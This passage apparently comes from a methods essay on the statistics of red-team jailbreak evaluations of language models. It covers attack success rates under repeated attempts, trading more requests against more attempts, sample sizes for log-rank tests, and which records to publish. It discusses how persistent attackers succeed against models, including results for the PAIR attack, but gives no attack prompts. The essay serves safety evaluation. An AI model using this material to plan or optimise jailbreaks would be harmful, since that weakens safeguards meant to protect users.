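| 20% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 12% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 51% | 50% | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 12% |

If ten attempts at each of 60 requests all fail, half of all requests could still have a 1% chance of success per attempt. An attacker who made 300 attempts at each of those would succeed on about 95% of them. More attempts per request lower the upper limit on the share of requests that are hard but possible to jailbreak, but not below 4.9%, because the test has only 60 requests.

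Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change our estimate of a model's harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no failure, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that ordinary test sets are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, so ten attempts at one request don't count as ten prompts.

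To be useful for comparing models, an attack also needs success rates that differ enough between weak and strong models; a high success rate alone isn't enough. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack would succeed on 90% of runs against a weak model and 10% against a strong one, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is the strong one by nine. If the rates were 90% and 85%, five failures in a row would multiply those odds by less than eight.

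Published zero results often lack the information these calculations need. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results in developers' reports. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted challenges with 30 attempts each. Tests in a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can directly replace the 600 in the rule of three. A reported 0% may also include some successes, since two in 500 attempts would round to 0%.

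### More requests or more attempts

The choice between more requests and more attempts depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If requests differ in difficulty with variance V₁, and the results of single attempts at one request vary with average variance V₂, the variance of an estimated ASR@1 is

(V₁ + V₂/n) / K.

More attempts per request reduce only the second term, while more requests reduce both. For the older model in the two-group example, V₁ is 0.036 and V₂ is 0.130.

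| Requests | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error of ASR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.9 points |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 2.5 points |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 1.7 points |

For 60 requests, going from ten to 100 attempts per request adds 5,400 attempts and barely improves the estimate. Testing 600 requests once each gives a more precise estimate than testing 60 requests 100 times each, and takes a tenth of the attempts. The additional requests must have new goals, however, because four wordings of one goal provide less information than four different goals.

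Testing each request once can't show what a persistent attacker would achieve, and testing it only a few times can also be falsely reassuring. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), three responses per prompt at temperature zero gave uniformly strong safety scores, and for several models most prompts had no failures. Responses to the same prompt at temperature zero are nearly identical, so these scores are weak evidence about repeated attempts.

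More attempts are also better when the tester cares only about the requests in the test set, such as a fixed list of the most dangerous questions, because V₁ then drops out of the formula. Part of V₁ also cancels when the tester gives two models the same requests, because a hard request is usually hard for both.

Advice about how many attempts to run can depend on an unstated definition of success. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and it recommends at least three responses per prompt. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and a request that yields three in 20 attempts is safe by majority vote. Three attempts drawn at random from those 20 would miss all the jailbreaks 60% of the time.

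Forecasts for large budgets need several attempts per request, though not many. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated the parameter that governs long-run survival most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With their real data, the division hardly mattered. For a total of about 8,000 attempts, the average forecast error was 2.3 percentage points with 40 requests and 200 attempts each, and 2.2 points with 159 requests and 50 attempts each. With about 800 attempts, the error was between 3.0 and 3.5 points, and 80 requests with ten attempts each did best. (The paper's table lists both totals as ten times larger, but these are the products of its own figures.)

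Prompts don't all need the same testing budget. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) chooses prompts at random, with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of testing each is expected to need. A prompt expected to need 100 times as much testing as another is therefore a tenth as likely to be chosen, unless either probability is capped at 100%. Because the probabilities are known, the analyst can correct for the uneven selection by giving more weight to prompts that were less likely to be chosen.

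For a log-rank test, the number of jailbreaks matters more than the number of requests. Royston and Parmar give a standard figure of about 510 events for a 90% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75. The usual approximation for two equal groups is

events needed = 42 / (ln HR)²,

which gives 88 jailbreaks for a hazard ratio of 0.5. If about 10% of requests succeed within the budget, that means about 440 requests on each model. By this formula, Topol's comparison of Llama and Qwen, with ten jailbreaks in total, could reliably detect only a nearly eightfold difference in hazard.

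### What to record

Most of these analyses require the results of individual attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen et al.) ends with a list of records that would let others check and repeat a test. The table gives the records that matter most for a survival analysis.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The stopping rule, and the score or decision that ended each run | Separating spent budgets from successes and early endings |
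| Every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries | Calculating success at any smaller budget, or with another judge |
| The outcome for each request | Paired comparisons between models |
| Calls to the target, helper models and judges, counted separately | Comparing attacks by more than one measure of effort |
| Unmodified requests, repeated as often as the attack | Separating the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition |
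| Several complete runs of the test | Measuring how much the results vary by chance |

The repeated baseline works like a placebo group. If an attack gets five responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request both once and five times. In their own benchmark, the PAIR attack succeeded on 34% of requests to Vicuna-7B, compared with 24% for the unmodified requests. But each unmodified request got one response, while PAIR could collect up to nine and submit three to the judge, so repetition alone might explain the ten-point difference. On Llama 2, 100 responses to each unmodified request were enough for a 50% success rate, so an attack that reached 55% with the same number would have added little.

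Collecting many responses within one run does not replace repeating the whole test, because those responses share the same starting prompts and settings. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their complete experiment or keep full histories of the attempts, so they describe the differences they found without calling them statistically significant.

Publishing every prompt and response could spread working attacks. The survival analysis needs only an identifier for the request and its group, the attempt number, the model version, the verdict and the reason the run ended. A red team can publish those fields and give the prompts and responses only to people who need to check the verdicts.
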